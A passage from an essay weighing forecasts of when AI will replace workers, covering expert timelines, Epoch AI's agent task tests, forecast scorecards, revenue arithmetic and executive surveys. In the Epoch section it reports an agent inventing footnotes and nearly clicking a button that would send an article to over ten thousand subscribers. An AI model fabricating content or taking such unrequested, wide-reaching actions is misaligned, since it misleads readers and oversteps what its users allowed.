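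*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports much later dates from a panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute. The panel forecast when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens by 2100, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster (someone with an exceptional record at prediction) in 2047.

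The two dates differ partly because the questions differ. AI could replace the best AI researchers while still being worse than a good therapist or negotiator, but the panel's milestone requires it to outperform people in every occupation. Employers can't tell from either date when to expect fewer accounts clerks. AI could take over most of a clerk's work decades before it outperforms every kind of professional, or a company that hasn't redesigned its approval process could keep its clerks for years after AI outperforms them.

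Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) bases its forecasts on particular tasks. In February, an Epoch AI researcher gave AI agents three pieces of real work, then estimated when an agent would do each well enough for its work to be used.

| Task | Result in February 2026 | Chance of success by end of 2026 | Even odds by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuild an interactive website for an economic model | Working site with wrong results | 10% | Late 2027 |
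| Write an article from supplied data, with two rounds of feedback | Easier to rewrite from scratch | 5% | Late 2028 or early 2029 |
| Copy a finished article onto two websites | Main text copied to one site, footnotes invented | 10% | Mid-2028 |

The third task usually takes the researcher about two hours, as long as our $120 task. None of the three attempts failed because of the price. One agent struggled to copy and paste the text. Another copied the text but made up the footnotes, and at one point held its cursor over the button that would have sent the article to more than ten thousand subscribers.

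The researcher doesn't expect to lose the job even once AI can do all three. When AI learns to prepare good questions for a podcast, for example, the hard part becomes asking good follow-ups during the conversation. People who predict replacement based on when AI will do a job's most obvious task are therefore likely to predict it too early. This argument is persuasive for varied jobs like the researcher's, but weaker for someone who processes the same kind of form all day.

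Part of this forecast has already proved too low. Epoch AI expected agents to reach a time horizon of roughly one day by the end of 2026, but by November the best could finish software tasks that take a person about a working week.

The writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026) and found that almost everyone's were too low. Todd himself had predicted that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, by the end of 2026, but they reached 94% by September. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annual revenue of $90 billion by the end of the year, but by Todd's count it had reached $100 billion by July.

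Those results are a good reason to distrust forecasts that AI's abilities will improve slowly, but revenue is a poor measure of AI's effect on jobs. If customers had spent all $100 billion on replacing office workers at 3% of their cost, they would have replaced $3.3 trillion worth of labour a year, or about 28 million people as expensive as our worker. The employment data show no job losses on that scale, so most of the money must have paid for something else, such as helping existing staff or doing work that nobody did before. But $1 billion spent at the same ratio could replace about 285,000 people, and that spending would be hard to notice in the revenue figures.

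Fairlie and Wu report that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said he expected AI to have displaced more workers by now. In 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, predicted that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to between 10% and 20% within one to five years. US unemployment was 4.2% in September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Job Growth Cools as Research Flags Slower Hiring for Young Workers* (2026). Amodei's prediction could still come true, since the five years run until 2030, but the first year has passed.

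The executives whom Yotzov and colleagues surveyed decide whom their firms employ, so they were forecasting something closer to replacement. On average they expected AI to reduce employment at their firms by 0.7% over three years, and those in the United States expected 1.2%. About a quarter expected some reduction. The researchers asked a small group in Britain how the cuts would happen, and this group expected about two-thirds of the reduction to come from hiring fewer people.

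Executives in these surveys have predicted their own firms' headcount a year ahead fairly accurately. They have less experience with AI, which they use for an average of only 1.5 hours a week, and their expectations are changing quickly. In early 2025, British executives expected a cut of 0.8%. Less than a year later, they expected a cut of 1.4%.
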